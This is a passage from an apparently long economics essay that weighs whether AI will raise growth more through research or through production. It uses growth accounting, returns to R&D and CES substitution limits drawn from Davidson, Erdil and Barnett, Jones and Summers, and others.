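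But AI may change those shares. Besiroglu and colleagues studied deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, in two computer-vision tasks. They estimated that a competitive research sector using it would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as current American science and engineering research. They see this as good for growth, because investment can increase the stock of computers much faster than population growth can increase the number of scientists. More computers make scientists more productive, the resulting discoveries raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more computers.

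In their model, the long-run growth of ideas depends on population growth n and on three exponents:

growth of ideas = n × (β + γ) / (1 − β − θ)

β measures how strongly research responds to capital, γ how strongly it responds to labour, and θ how much existing knowledge helps. They set γ at 0.4 and θ at 0.5. If population grows at 1 percent and capital receives a fifth of research spending, β is 0.1 and ideas grow at 1.25 percent a year. If capital's share rises to a third, β is 0.2 and the growth rate is 2 percent.

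Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that if such methods spread throughout American research, productivity growth would be 1.7 to 2 times its average over the past 70 years. This is a serious argument for the research channel, but the estimate describes the growth rate an economy eventually settles into. To reach that rate, the economy must first build up computers and cumulative research, so AI could still raise output sooner through production.

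### Equal proportions are not equal effort

All these comparisons are between equal proportional increases in production and research, which require very different amounts of AI labour. Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion, roughly half of it paid to labour, and world spending on research and development at about $2 trillion. If 70 percent of research spending pays for labour, research labour costs $1.4 trillion, compared with nearly $49 trillion for cognitive labour in everything else. Doubling the labour in production therefore takes about 35 times as much AI labour as doubling the labour in research, so research could still return more per dollar of AI labour.

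Research is also small enough for AI to multiply it many times over, which would shorten the delay. Doubling TFP with r at 0.32 requires cumulative research to reach 8.7 times its trend. If yearly research rose a hundredfold overnight and equipment kept pace, this would take about two years, or a little over six with the crowding in the earlier table. But nobody could arrange such an increase soon, because the labour alone would be worth about $140 trillion a year at today's wages, nearly three times the value of all the cognitive labour now in production.

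Davidson expects an AI worker to have a larger advantage over a person in research than in production. He estimates that an AI able to do everything a human researcher does would be worth about 60 people in research. A factor of three comes from not needing sleep or leisure, a factor of two from better motivation, and a factor of about ten from thinking faster. The last factor is the advantage of one researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast over a thousand separate researchers, who would duplicate some of each other's work.

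He leaves out the gain from speed in goods production and arrives at a factor of only six. A delivery driver who thinks ten times as fast still has to drive at the speed of traffic. If these guesses are right, research gets ten times as much effective labour as production from the same number of AI workers. Research would then jump sharply at the start, but the cumulative total would still take time to rise.

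### New capital

Production's head start over research shrinks if AI workers soon run out of machines to work with. In the fuller version of Davidson's model, where inputs can't replace one another so easily, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold unless capital grows or technology improves.

Countries have built capital quickly before. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* cites South Korea, whose capital stock grew by about 13.2 percent a year at its peak, and China, whose electricity production grew by about 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. At South Korea's pace, a capital stock doubles in about five and a half years. Over the same period, doubling yearly research would raise TFP by about 6 percent. Building up capital therefore takes years even at the fastest historical pace, but gains from research take at least as long.

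The engineer thinks AI could beat those records, because much of the cost of advanced machinery is the cost of skilled labour. A hospital MRI scanner can cost more than a million dollars, largely because its magnet requires complex, specialised equipment that manufacturers make in small numbers. If AI supplied the skilled labour, the scanner might become much cheaper. The evidence for this is thin, because the engineer got the breakdown of costs from an AI model and didn't trust its exact figures.

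A solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used in making it. An economy that ran entirely on solar power and still needed as much electricity per unit of output couldn't grow by more than about 100 percent a year. This physical limit is far above any growth rate in this debate.

However, the same post tentatively suggests that the main limits on new capital goods are design, research and coordination, rather than how much material factories can handle. If AI workers could build any number of existing scanners but the economy needed a cheaper design first, production would have to wait for research. How much this matters depends on how far the economy can grow by building more machines from existing designs.

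### Demand for more of the same

Davidson raises a related objection to his own argument. Beyond a certain point, people want new kinds of goods rather than more of the same, so extra production is worth little until research invents something new to produce. The engineer likewise doubts that very rapid growth would mean ten houses and ten aeroplanes per person, and expects increasingly elaborate hospitals and medical equipment instead.

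The objection is sound, but it probably doesn't apply to the first few doublings of output. Average income worldwide is only about $10,000 a year. If it doubled or even quadrupled, most people could spend the extra money on things that richer people already buy and that need no new inventions, such as better housing, more medical care and private tuition. The limit would come sooner in rich countries, and much sooner in particular industries, such as insurance claims settlement.

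So r may also understate the value of research in an economy full of AI labour, because it was estimated from a period when production inputs grew slowly and people rarely ran out of uses for them. If production expanded much faster than the supply of new products, each new product would give idle AI workers something worth making, and research would be worth more than its historical record implies.

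### Regulation and the delay before use

Davidson also concedes that technology, social attitudes and regulation may hold back AI in goods and services more than in research. For instance, an AI system may need a licence to treat patients but not to search for promising molecules. If the difference is large enough, research can meet the condition for matching production.

Regulating AI in production can make research the larger source of growth in the long run, even though production still raises output sooner. Suppose that regulation keeps AI to 10 percent of the cognitive tasks in production while AI does 30 percent of those in research, and that effective compute again grows at 100 percent a year. Production then adds 5 percentage points to annual growth. Research eventually adds 6.7 points, but it takes almost 12 years to overtake production.

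Regulation also applies to the use of research discoveries. A molecule that AI finds without a licence still has to pass clinical trials before doctors can prescribe it, and a new building material has to satisfy the building code. Davidson's concession is about how easily AI can do research, but output depends on people using the results. A country that keeps AI out of its hospitals might also be slow to approve AI's discoveries.

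Even where regulators have no objection, someone has to test a discovery, turn it into a product and persuade customers to change what they buy. The calculations above leave out the time this takes, and the estimate of r doesn't capture it. When research and TFP both grow steadily, a constant delay between them doesn't change either growth rate, so the ratio is the same whether discoveries take one year or fifteen to reach the factory. If the delay were five years, research in the regulated economy would overtake production after about 17 years instead of 12.

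The delay varies a lot between fields. A company can install better scheduling software on its existing computers in an afternoon, whereas a new battery may need a new factory. Production has delays too, mostly at the beginning, while a company works out how to fit AI into its operations. Once it has done so for a task, it can add more AI workers to that task without repeating the process, but each new discovery has to be tested and adopted.

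## How much of economic growth comes from research

As part of their case for production, Erdil and Barnett estimate in an essay for Epoch AI that research and development has produced only about 20 percent of the growth in American labour productivity (output per hour of work) since 1988. They want a compelling reason to believe that AI would reverse this pattern.

Labour productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of this came from capital deepening, as workers got more machines, buildings and software to work with. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.8 percentage points. American government statisticians attribute 0.2 of those points to privately funded research. Erdil and Barnett relied on an economic study's estimate that public research accounted for a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. Private and public research together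 contributed 0.4 points out of 1.9, which is 21 percent.

### Newer figures and a missing piece

The main figures have changed little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts labour productivity growth at 2.0 percent a year from 1987 to 2024, TFP growth at 0.9 percent, and the contribution of private research still at 0.2 points. Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023) first credited public research with a quarter of TFP growth, but the December 2025 version lowers this to a fifth. They estimate that public research has contributed 0.19 points a year since 1990, so Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.2 is still about right.

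However, the Bureau's 0.2 points cover only part of what private research contributes. In *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the Bureau explains that the figure measures spillovers, the benefits to firms other than the one that paid for the research. Statisticians count the paying firm's own benefits under capital deepening because they treat research as an asset that the firm owns. Erdil and Barnett left out these benefits, which come to about 0.1 points a year.

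| Contribution to annual growth, in percentage points | Erdil and Barnett, 1988–2022 | Newer figures, 1987–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Private research: benefits to other firms | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Private research: benefits to the firm that paid | left out | 0.1 |
| Public research | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All research | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Research as a share of labour productivity growth | 21% | 25% |

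The Bureau rounds its figures to a tenth of a percentage point. The figures are so small that research's share before rounding could be anywhere from 19 to 30 percent.

The estimate for public research has further problems. Fieldhouse and Mertens examined the research budgets Congress has approved since the Second World War for five agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They selected large changes that didn't seem to be responses to economic conditions, and followed productivity for 15 years after each one. When civilian research budgets rose enough to add 1 percent to the government's stock of research, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 percent. Part of that gain came from roads, schools and other public works built in the same years. Without that part, the gain was 0.11 percent.

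The result depends heavily on the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the space race caused unusually large budget changes. Without those years, the estimate is much less certain. The paper found no reliable effect of military research in either direction, so it counted that contribution as zero. If military research has helped civilian industry, 0.2 points is too low.

The figure for private research is even less certain, because nobody can directly observe how much one firm's knowledge is worth to another. In its calculations for the whole economy, the Bureau has assumed that private research returns 30 percent a year and public research 10 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the return on civilian public research at 140 to 210 percent.

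Figures for single years aren't much help. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that firms' own benefits from research added 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth in 2020, nothing in 2021 and 0.3 points in 2024. The Bureau measures research capital per hour worked, so the figure jumped when the pandemic cut hours and dropped when people returned to work.

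### Elasticities and spending

An input's share of past growth depends on how fast that input grew, so Erdil and Barnett also compare elasticities, the percentages by which output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. They put the elasticity at about 0.6 for labour and probably 0.12 for research. The figure for research rises to about 0.3 if they assume, as Bloom and colleagues do, that research causes all TFP growth. They consider that assumption unsupported, but point out that even 0.3 is only half the figure for labour.

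They find some support for their estimates in how Americans invest. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research, a ratio of five to one. In their accounting, capital deepening contributes 50 percent of productivity growth and private research 10 percent, the same ratio. The two ratios would be expected to match if investors put money wherever it adds most to growth and returns diminish equally fast for both uses.

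The match is probably a coincidence, because investors respond to what they earn themselves, whereas the 10 percent consists entirely of benefits to other firms. The benefits that firms earn from their own research are the 0.1 points in capital deepening, about an eighth of the 0.8 points from all other capital. The comparison of elasticities is much stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on investors' motives or on how fast research grew in the past.

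### Capital that follows discoveries

Some of the growth that economists attribute to capital deepening wouldn't have happened without research. If a discovery makes a factory 1 percent more productive, another machine in that factory also becomes more profitable, so the owner buys more machines. These raise output further, which makes still more machines worth buying. With labour's share of income at 0.6 and capital's at 0.4, the total gain is

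1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1/0.6 = 1.67 percent

Dividing research's 0.4 points by 0.6 gives 0.67 points, which raises research's share of productivity growth from about 20 percent to about 35 percent. With the newer figures and the missing 0.1 points, the share is about 40 percent.

The adjustment fits American data well. TFP growth contributed 0.9 points a year and a more skilled workforce contributed 0.3. Dividing their sum by 0.6 gives 2.0, which matches the actual growth of labour productivity. So capital accumulation over this period appears to have been almost entirely a response to better technology and skills, rather than an independent cause of growth.

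Erdil and Barnett could reply that production gets the same boost. Including the extra capital makes research look more important relative to capital, but doesn't change its importance relative to labour, which is what AI would supply.

Some discoveries are useful only once someone builds them into new equipment, as with a better microprocessor, and that extra capital also costs money. Jones and Summers (2022) account for this cost in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*. The United States spends about 2.7 percent of national output on research and another 4 percent on net private investment. If the benefits of research require both, the benefit per dollar is 60 percent lower than when only research spending is counted.

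Neither share is wrong. About 25 percent of growth came directly from research, and about 40 percent would have been lost without it.

### The value of an extra dollar

Research might contribute a small share of growth because the country spends so little on it. Dividing an input's elasticity by its share of output gives the amount that an extra dollar of the input adds to output. For labour, both numbers are about 0.6, so an extra dollar's worth of labour adds about a dollar. For research, Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of 0.12 and a 2.7% share of output give 0.12/0.027 = 4.4, so spending an extra dollar on research every year would eventually raise output by $4.40 a year. With their higher elasticity of 0.3, the gain is $11.

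These are long-run gains, and the wait reduces their value. Jones and Summers account for this by imagining that the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes where it left off. The country saves 2.7 percent of a year's output. But every later improvement arrives a year late, so income in every future year is 1.8 percent lower than it would have been. If we discount the future at 5 percent a year, that permanent loss is worth 0.018/0.05 = 36 percent of a year's output. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar spent on research.

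The same figures give a 67 percent rate of return. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, explains this as the interest rate an ordinary investment would have to pay to be as attractive as research.

This starting figure is far too high for comparing research with production. It rests on the assumptions that research causes all growth and produces benefits immediately, and it measures the return on the average dollar of research spending rather than the next dollar. Jones and Summers correct for the delay. Product development takes about three years to produce benefits, applied research six and basic research twenty. Because most of the money goes to development, the average delay is 6.5 years, which lowers the benefit to $9.60 per dollar spent.

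An extra dollar buys less than the average dollar because of duplication (λ in the idea production function) and because ideas get harder to find (φ). In that notation, Jones and Summers's formula is

marginal benefit / average benefit = λ / (1 + (λ + φ − 1) × g/d)

Here g is the growth of income and d is the discount rate. In Jones and Summers's middle case, the extra dollar is worth 68 percent as much as the average one. But they assume that research effort has grown at 2 percent a year, in line with the American labour force, whereas Bloom and colleagues found 4.3 percent. If so much extra effort produced no extra growth, additional research must be less effective than Jones and Summers suppose. If effort grew at 4.3 percent and λ is two thirds, as Davidson guesses, then φ is 1.59 and the extra dollar is worth only 46 percent as much as the average one.

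The table applies the corrections one after another.

| Assumptions | Benefit per dollar of research |
|---|---|
| Research causes all growth and pays off at once | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Extra dollar instead of average dollar | $4.40 |
| Leaving out growth from the capital that follows discoveries | $2.70 |
| Research directly causes 25 percent of growth, instead of 60 percent | $1.10 |

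The last two rows are the fairest to compare with production, where an extra dollar of labour adds about a dollar if the stock of machines stays the same. Research still adds more, but the gap is much smaller than the usual estimates of its social return suggest. With Erdil and Barnett's original 20 percent, research would add slightly less than production, at about 90 cents.

Studies of actual changes in research spending give higher figures. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that a dollar of civilian public research produces benefits worth $7.43, even with a discount rate of 7 percent. They compare their results with a study of American firms, which used changes in tax incentives to estimate a 55 percent return on private research. Research loses value at a rate of 16 percent a year in their formula, so that return gives 0.55/(0.07 + 0.16), or about $2.40 in benefits per dollar spent.

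The kind of research probably accounts for much of the gap between $7.43 and $2.40. About 34 cents of each federal dollar for civilian research goes to basic research, compared with 6 cents of each private dollar. Basic research is hard to keep secret or sell, so more of its benefit goes to other people.

An extra dollar spent on research probably adds more to economic growth than one spent on production, perhaps two or three times as much. Research's low share of past growth is therefore a poor reason to keep AI workers out of research, especially while they are scarce.

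### Who gets the benefit

Companies will decide how to use most AI systems, and they care about their own profits. In the Bureau's figures, firms that pay for research receive only about 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points that it adds to growth. Erdil and Barnett infer that companies will use most AI systems for tasks unrelated to research.

Suppose a company can assign a million dollars' worth of AI labour to either its factories or its laboratory. In the factories, the AI workers add a million dollars to output, and the company can expect to collect roughly that much. In the laboratory, they produce benefits worth $2.7 million to the country, but the company collects only a third of that, or $900,000, so it chooses the factories, although the country would gain more from the laboratory.

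This is a good argument about where AI will work, but it also suggests that AI would be useful in research. Companies that collect a third of the benefit of research stop funding it long before its value to everyone falls to the level of other investments, so they turn down many good projects.

Governments could pay for those projects. They already fund about a quarter of American research, and Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that additional civilian research would pay for itself in the long run if the government collected at least 9 cents in tax from each dollar of extra output. AI labour might make it easier for governments to expand research programmes, since they wouldn't have to wait for universities to train more scientists.

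But the returns to research have been high for decades, and governments have still passed up the chance to invest more. American public research grew much more slowly after the 1960s. Fieldhouse and Mertens think this slowdown explains a fifth to a quarter of the fall in TFP growth from the first two postwar decades to the 1970s and 1980s.

Countries, like companies, don't capture all the benefits of their research. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States receives only about half the productivity benefits of its civilian public research. The rest goes abroad, mostly to poorer countries that can use published science or import equipment that contains the new technology. A government that cares only about its own economy will therefore spend too little on research, even if it understands the benefits perfectly.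 American figures also understate how much research adds to world growth, because they leave out these benefits abroad.

Companies can capture more of the gains from using AI in production than in research, so they have more incentive to put it into production in the near term, as Erdil and Barnett claim. A large public research programme could change that, but history gives little reason to expect one.

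### Learning on the job

Spillovers from private research and the effects of public research account for about 0.4 of the 0.9 percentage points of annual TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett attribute most of the remaining 0.5 points to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. These all belong to the production channel because they come from ordinary work.

Nobody has measured those contributions directly. The half point is what remains after economists subtract what they can estimate. It includes errors in the data, the movement of workers and capital between firms, and public infrastructure, which Fieldhouse and Mertens credit with 0.19 points a year from 1990 to 2009 and 0.09 from 2010 to 2021. If the spillovers from private research are larger than the Bureau assumes, part of the remainder also comes from research.

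Some learning needs no research. Jones and Summers mention an ironworks at Horndal in Sweden, where productivity rose although the owners seem to have made no formal investment. Erdil and Barnett also point out that TFP varies between places and periods for many reasons that seem important, which makes it hard to believe that research explains most of that variation.

Other learning depends on an earlier invention. Aircraft factories are a standard example of learning by doing, because workers need fewer hours per aircraft the more of one type they build. But someone has to design the aircraft first. Jones and Summers treat this kind of learning as a delayed benefit of the original research. On that view, the half point comes partly from research done years earlier and would shrink if new designs stopped arriving.

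The design would also have been worth much less if nobody had learned to build it cheaply. Growth accounting has no correct way to divide the gain between the designers and the factory, just as it can't divide output between people and AI when both are needed.

Barnett made a similar point when critics objected that he was underrating technology. He replied that technological progress depends on infrastructure, tools and the many people who build, test and distribute new products, as well as on explicit research. He claimed that automating research alone would raise output by significantly less than automating labour broadly.

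Barnett's reply makes his position easier to defend, but also closer to Amodei's and Hassabis's than it first appears. If AI designs a drug and other AI systems build the factory, run the trial and deliver the doses, Hassabis can credit the result to AI in science, while Barnett would attribute most of the work to production. They could agree on what happened and still disagree about which channel was larger.

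### Cures and new products

GDP leaves out very large benefits from cures. American life expectancy rose from 47 years in 1900 to 78.5 in 2018, and Jones and Summers cite an estimate that longer lives have been worth more to Americans than all the measured growth in their consumption. About 30 percent of American research spending goes to health, and the usual accounts include this cost but leave out much of the benefit.

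They try several ways of adding the value of longer life to their calculation. The average benefit per dollar rises from $13.30 to between $15.80 and $31.90, depending mostly on how much of people's total consumption they attribute to being alive and healthy. They call these estimates especially speculative.

GDP also misses some of the benefit of new and improved products. If a phone costs the same as last year's but takes better pictures, statisticians should record a fall in price, but they often record too small a fall or none. This makes measured inflation too high and measured growth too low. Jones and Summers cite an estimate that American inflation figures were still 0.65 percentage points a year too high after the government improved its methods in the late 1990s.

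If growth was understated by the full 0.65 points and research caused all the missing growth, research contributed 1.15 points out of 2.65, or 43 percent, instead of 25 percent. For an error of that size, 43 percent is an upper limit, because firms also improve their products through experience and better management.

Production has unmeasured benefits as well. A cheap AI tutor may help a child much more than its low price reflects, and a cure doesn't help patients who can't get an appointment. Clean water and campaigns against smoking lengthened many lives, although both depended on earlier research into germs and tobacco. Still, GDP probably misses more of the benefits of research, because it measures new products and medical advances worst.

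This weakens Erdil and Barnett's broader claim that most of AI's social value won't come from research, but it doesn't weaken their claim about GDP growth.

### What the past shares can predict

Research contributed about half a percentage point to growth each year because its elasticity is around 0.12 and research effort grew at 4.3 percent a year (0.12 × 4.3 = 0.52). If AI made research effort grow at 40 percent a year and the elasticity stayed the same, research would eventually add 4.8 points a year. Research's 20 or 25 percent share of growth comes from a period when the supply of researchers grew slowly, and there's no reason to expect it to hold once companies can run AI researchers on chips.

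The past shares are an even worse guide to the production channel. Labour's contribution to labour productivity is zero by definition, since labour productivity is output per hour of labour. AI workers in production could still add to it, because statisticians count only hours worked by people and would count AI workers as computers and software, under capital deepening.

Computers, software and similar assets added about 0.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth from 1987 to 2024, roughly as much as all research did. This is the closest historical comparison for the growth AI could add through its use in production, but not a very close one, because for most of that period computers helped people do their jobs and still needed a person to operate them.

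Elasticities are more useful for prediction. If the elasticity is 0.6 for labour and 0.12 for research, 8 percent annual growth in production labour adds 4.8 points, as much as 40 percent growth in research. But the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so 8 percent growth in production takes about four times as much AI labour as 40 percent growth in research. The comparison depends mainly on how companies and governments will divide AI workers between the two, which we can't learn from the record.

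Even the elasticities are estimated from data in which research inputs changed slowly. The largest change in the American data came during the space race, when Congress expanded research budgets several times over within about a decade. A hundredfold increase in research labour would be far larger than any economists have observed. The elasticity would fall if researchers ran out of equipment or promising projects, but it could rise if AI researchers shared their results instantly and duplicated less of each other's work.

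The benefit also depends on the kind of research. If companies pay for most AI research labour, they will probably use it as they use their human researchers, mainly to develop products they can sell. The benefit per dollar would then be closer to the $2.40 estimated for private research than to the $7.43 for public research.

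## How the tasks AI cannot do limit each channel

Most of the calculations so far set the elasticity of substitution at 1, which lets plentiful AI make up for scarce people and machines too easily. Economists relax that assumption with a production function whose constant elasticity of substitution (CES) is below 1. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti combine tasks into output this way. Davidson's full model, set out in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, has separate CES functions for goods and services, for chip research and for software research.

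For cognitive work, the function is

cognitive input = [f × (C/f)^ρ + (1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C/f is the amount of AI work on each automated task, and L/(1 − f) is the amount of human work on each remaining task. The exponent ρ sets the elasticity, 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is close to zero, the elasticity is close to 1 and the function behaves like the simpler formula used so far. Davidson's best guess for ρ, in the summary Open Philanthropy published, is −0.5, which gives an elasticity of 0.67.

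The difference is large even on the four-task claims desk. Sixteen times as much AI on one task doubled the total there, but with an elasticity of 0.67 it raises the total by 51 percent, and unlimited AI on that task would raise it by only 78 percent.

### Why abundant work loses weight

AI's weight is the percentage by which total input rises when the amount of AI rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the weight equals f, however much AI there is. In the CES function it is

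AI's weight = f × x^ρ / (f × x^ρ + 1 − f)

where x is the amount of AI work per automated task divided by the amount of human work per remaining task. Because ρ is negative, the weight falls as x rises.

Changes in prices explain why. Suppose an insurer's AI writes ten times as many letters as before. With an elasticity of 1, the price of a letter falls to a tenth of what it was, relative to the price of other tasks, and spending on letters stays the same share of the total. With an elasticity of 0.67, the relative price falls to about a thirtieth, so all the letters are worth only a third as much as before. Davidson compares this to farming, which has shrunk as a share of the economy as machines took over the work, while education and health care have grown.

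### The effect on the overtaking point

When AI does a quarter of the tasks in software research and ten times as much work per task as people do, its weight is

0.25 × 0.316 / (0.25 × 0.316 + 0.75) = 0.095

If effective compute grows at 100 percent a year, AI adds about 10 percentage points to the growth of research input, instead of the 25 in Davidson's first calculation. AI would have to do about 51 percent of the tasks for its weight to reach 0.25.

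A weight of 0.20 is enough for AI's contribution to exceed people's, because people contribute less as AI takes over tasks. The last column of the table uses this lower threshold.

| AI work per automated task, relative to human work per remaining task | AI's weight when it does 25% of tasks | Automated share at which AI overtakes people |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 times | 0.19 | 0.26 |
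| 5 times | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 100 times | 0.03 | 0.71 |

Davidson guessed the correction to 0.35 rather than calculating it. A note in the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that a colleague might calculate it with an exponent of −0.5. In the table, his guess is about right if AI does a little under five times as much work per task as people do.

With ten times as much work per task, the overtaking point rises from 0.21 to 0.45 for chip research and from 0.36 to 0.64 for spending on compute. These figures still assume that AI can make up for scarce equipment too easily, so the true ones are higher. Using the faster growth rates of 2025 and 2026 would lower them. In the middle case for software research, the point rises from 0.13 to 0.33.

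The share of tasks AI must do to keep level with people rises as AI gets more plentiful. Suppose AI does 20 percent of software research tasks and has just drawn level with people. If effective compute then grows 100 percent a year and the number of researchers grows 25 percent, AI's weight starts to fall. To stay level, AI would have to do 35 percent of the tasks after three years and 47 percent after five.

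A low weight means that more AI on the same tasks would add little, even if AI has already contributed a lot. Davidson calculates that automating half of all tasks multiplies total input by at least 2, because people can concentrate on the other half, and by as much as 8 if AI is unlimited. The range is 1.25 to 1.95 for 20 percent of tasks and 4 to 64 for 75 percent.

The upper figures come from raising 1/(1 − f) to the third power. They imply that further automation is very valuable once AI is plentiful. Automating 60 percent of tasks instead of 50 nearly doubles total input, because unlimited AI can then do tasks that were holding back the rest. Limited substitution raises the overtaking point and also makes it a worse guide to AI's importance, because the overtaking point leaves out this gain.

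### The fourfold limit on production

Limited substitution also reduces the 5 points that AI would add to annual output growth by doing a tenth of cognitive tasks. If AI does ten times as much work per task as people do on theirs, it adds only 1.7 points. The proportional reduction is the same for research if AI is equally plentiful there, so production keeps its lead. But AI is likely to be more plentiful in research, which employs few people and where Davidson expects each AI worker to have a larger advantage over a person. If AI did a hundred times as much work per task as people, its weight would be only a third as large as at ten times, and research would fall further behind production in its contribution to growth.

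Even AI that does every cognitive task will run short of something else. The same kind of function gives the fourfold limit on GDP that Davidson states in a footnote, with capital and technology fixed. If we measure capital and cognitive labour relative to today's amounts, and give each a weight of 0.5, then

output = [0.5 × capital^ρ + 0.5 × (cognitive labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, the second term shrinks toward zero as cognitive labour grows. Capital still equals 1, so output approaches 0.5^(−2) = 4 times its present level. Ten times as much cognitive labour raises output to 2.3 times its present level, and a hundred times as much raises it to 3.3 times. If AI can do only half of the cognitive tasks, the limit is about 2.2 times, however many copies of it run.

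The published summary gives a limit of about sixfold instead, which would need an exponent of −0.39 and an elasticity of 0.72. So Davidson seems to have used slightly different exponents in the two places. Little evidence supports either figure, and he calls the sixfold one a "wild guess".

The limit is very sensitive to this guess. Unlimited cognitive labour would only double output if the exponent were −1, but would raise it 14-fold if the exponent were −0.26.

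### Is research limited less?

Davidson guesses that unlimited AI would speed up chip research about a hundredfold without any extra equipment, far more than the sixfold limit on GDP. Part of the gap comes from the smaller weight he gives to capital in research, 0.3 instead of 0.5, which alone would raise the limit from 6 to 22. The rest comes from his assumption that clever researchers can work around a shortage of equipment more easily than producers can, which means an exponent of about −0.26.

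Davidson's reason is a thought experiment about billions of copies of the world's smartest people, all thinking a hundred times as fast as they do now. He finds it plausible that they could speed up research enormously, whereas they couldn't increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much with today's technology. For example, they could plan many houses, but people would still have to build them.

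A good researcher can often learn more from the same experiment. If AI doubled the fraction of drug candidates that succeed in trials, each trial would on average yield twice as many drugs, with no additional patients. But some research is mostly experiment, and thinking faster doesn't make cells grow faster. If trials took six of the ten years needed to develop a drug, an AI that did everything else instantly would make development only about 1.7 times as fast.

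AI could also run out of data. It can reanalyse all published measurements of a protein, but once it has learned what it can from them, somebody has to take new ones. Davidson left data out of his model of AI development and listed this as a limitation. In AI research, the closest equivalent of laboratory equipment is the computing power for experiments.

The table shows how the limits on the two channels depend on the exponent, with capital and equipment held at present levels. The last column gives the TFP gain if research stays at its limit permanently, using returns to research of 0.32.

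| Exponent | Elasticity | Limit on output from AI in production | Limit on yearly research | Eventual gain in TFP from that research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.26 | 0.79 | 14-fold | 100-fold | 4.4-fold |
| −0.39 | 0.72 | 6-fold | 22-fold | 2.7-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4-fold | 11-fold | 2.2-fold |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.5-fold |

Research has the higher limit in every row, but it adds less to GDP because a hundredfold increase in research doesn't raise productivity a hundredfold. Even if research has Davidson's favourable exponent of −0.26 and production has −0.39, output rises 6-fold from AI in production and 4.4-fold from AI in research.

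A shortage of equipment is much cheaper to relieve in research than in the rest of the economy. By Davidson's figures for the world economy, research uses about $0.6 trillion worth of capital a year and all other production uses about $49 trillion. Doubling the equipment in every laboratory would cost less than 1 percent of world output, while doing the same for all other factories, offices and machines would take years of very high investment. The more serious limits on research are therefore those that money can't easily remove, such as the length of a drug trial.

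### Benjamin Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats these limits in the most detail, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He divides research into tasks that either people or machines can do, where "machines" include telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget decides how much to spend on each task, and uses a machine only if it does more work per dollar than a person.

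The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and an exponent that measures how well one task can substitute for another. If the exponent is negative, meaning the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, the gain is limited even if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks. If it is zero or positive, the gain has no limit, provided machines do at least some of the tasks.

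In the model, a small percentage rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by that percentage multiplied by the machines' share of the research budget. Labour's share is around two thirds in American and OECD data, so Jones uses a third for machines. A 1 percent rise in machine productivity then speeds up progress by about a third of a percent.

For unlimited improvements, he usually sets the exponent at −1, an elasticity of 0.5. Making every machine infinitely productive at the tasks machines now do would speed up progress by a factor of

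(2/3)^(−2) = 2.25

Part of this gain comes from hiring. Once machines cost almost nothing, the laboratory can spend the third of its budget that used to go to machines on people, and employ 1.5 times as many. If no more researchers were available, the limit would be 1.5 instead of 2.25. Such a shortage could easily occur if every laboratory tried to hire at once.

Jones finds that the limit falls to 1.44 if AI improves only half of the work that machines do, leaving the microscopes and buildings as they are. Extending automation without improving it has limits too. If machines do half the tasks today and take over the rest at their present productivity, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.25.

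AI can do far more if it both takes over human tasks and becomes infinitely good at them. Jones finds a limit of 4 if it takes over a quarter of the tasks people now do, and 225 if it takes over 90 percent. These figures assume that all other machines also become infinitely productive, which is a strange assumption for equipment such as centrifuges. The table also shows the limits if half of today's spending on machines goes to equipment that AI can't improve.

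| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Limit if all machines become infinitely productive | Limit if half of machine spending goes to unchanged equipment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 |

Jones also calculates that a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over about half of human research tasks, even if it were infinitely good at them. If it takes over 60 percent, machines need to become about a hundred times as productive, but if it takes over 80 percent, ten times is enough. Including the unchanged equipment raises the minimum share to 78 percent.

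He applies this result to Amodei's idea of millions of AI geniuses in a data centre. If more than half of the tasks people do in a field have to happen outside the data centre, no number of geniuses could speed the field up tenfold. Pure mathematics and software design could speed up enormously because they are mostly thought, but drug development and particle physics probably couldn't.

Even an 18-fold speed-up in research would have a very large effect on the whole economy. With the delay and returns to research used earlier, if yearly research suddenly rose 18-fold and stayed that far above its old trend, TFP would be about 18 percent above its trend after one year and 84 percent above after ten. It would eventually level off at about 2.5 times its trend. Jones likewise expects the speed-up to be largest at first, because ideas get harder to find as research advances.

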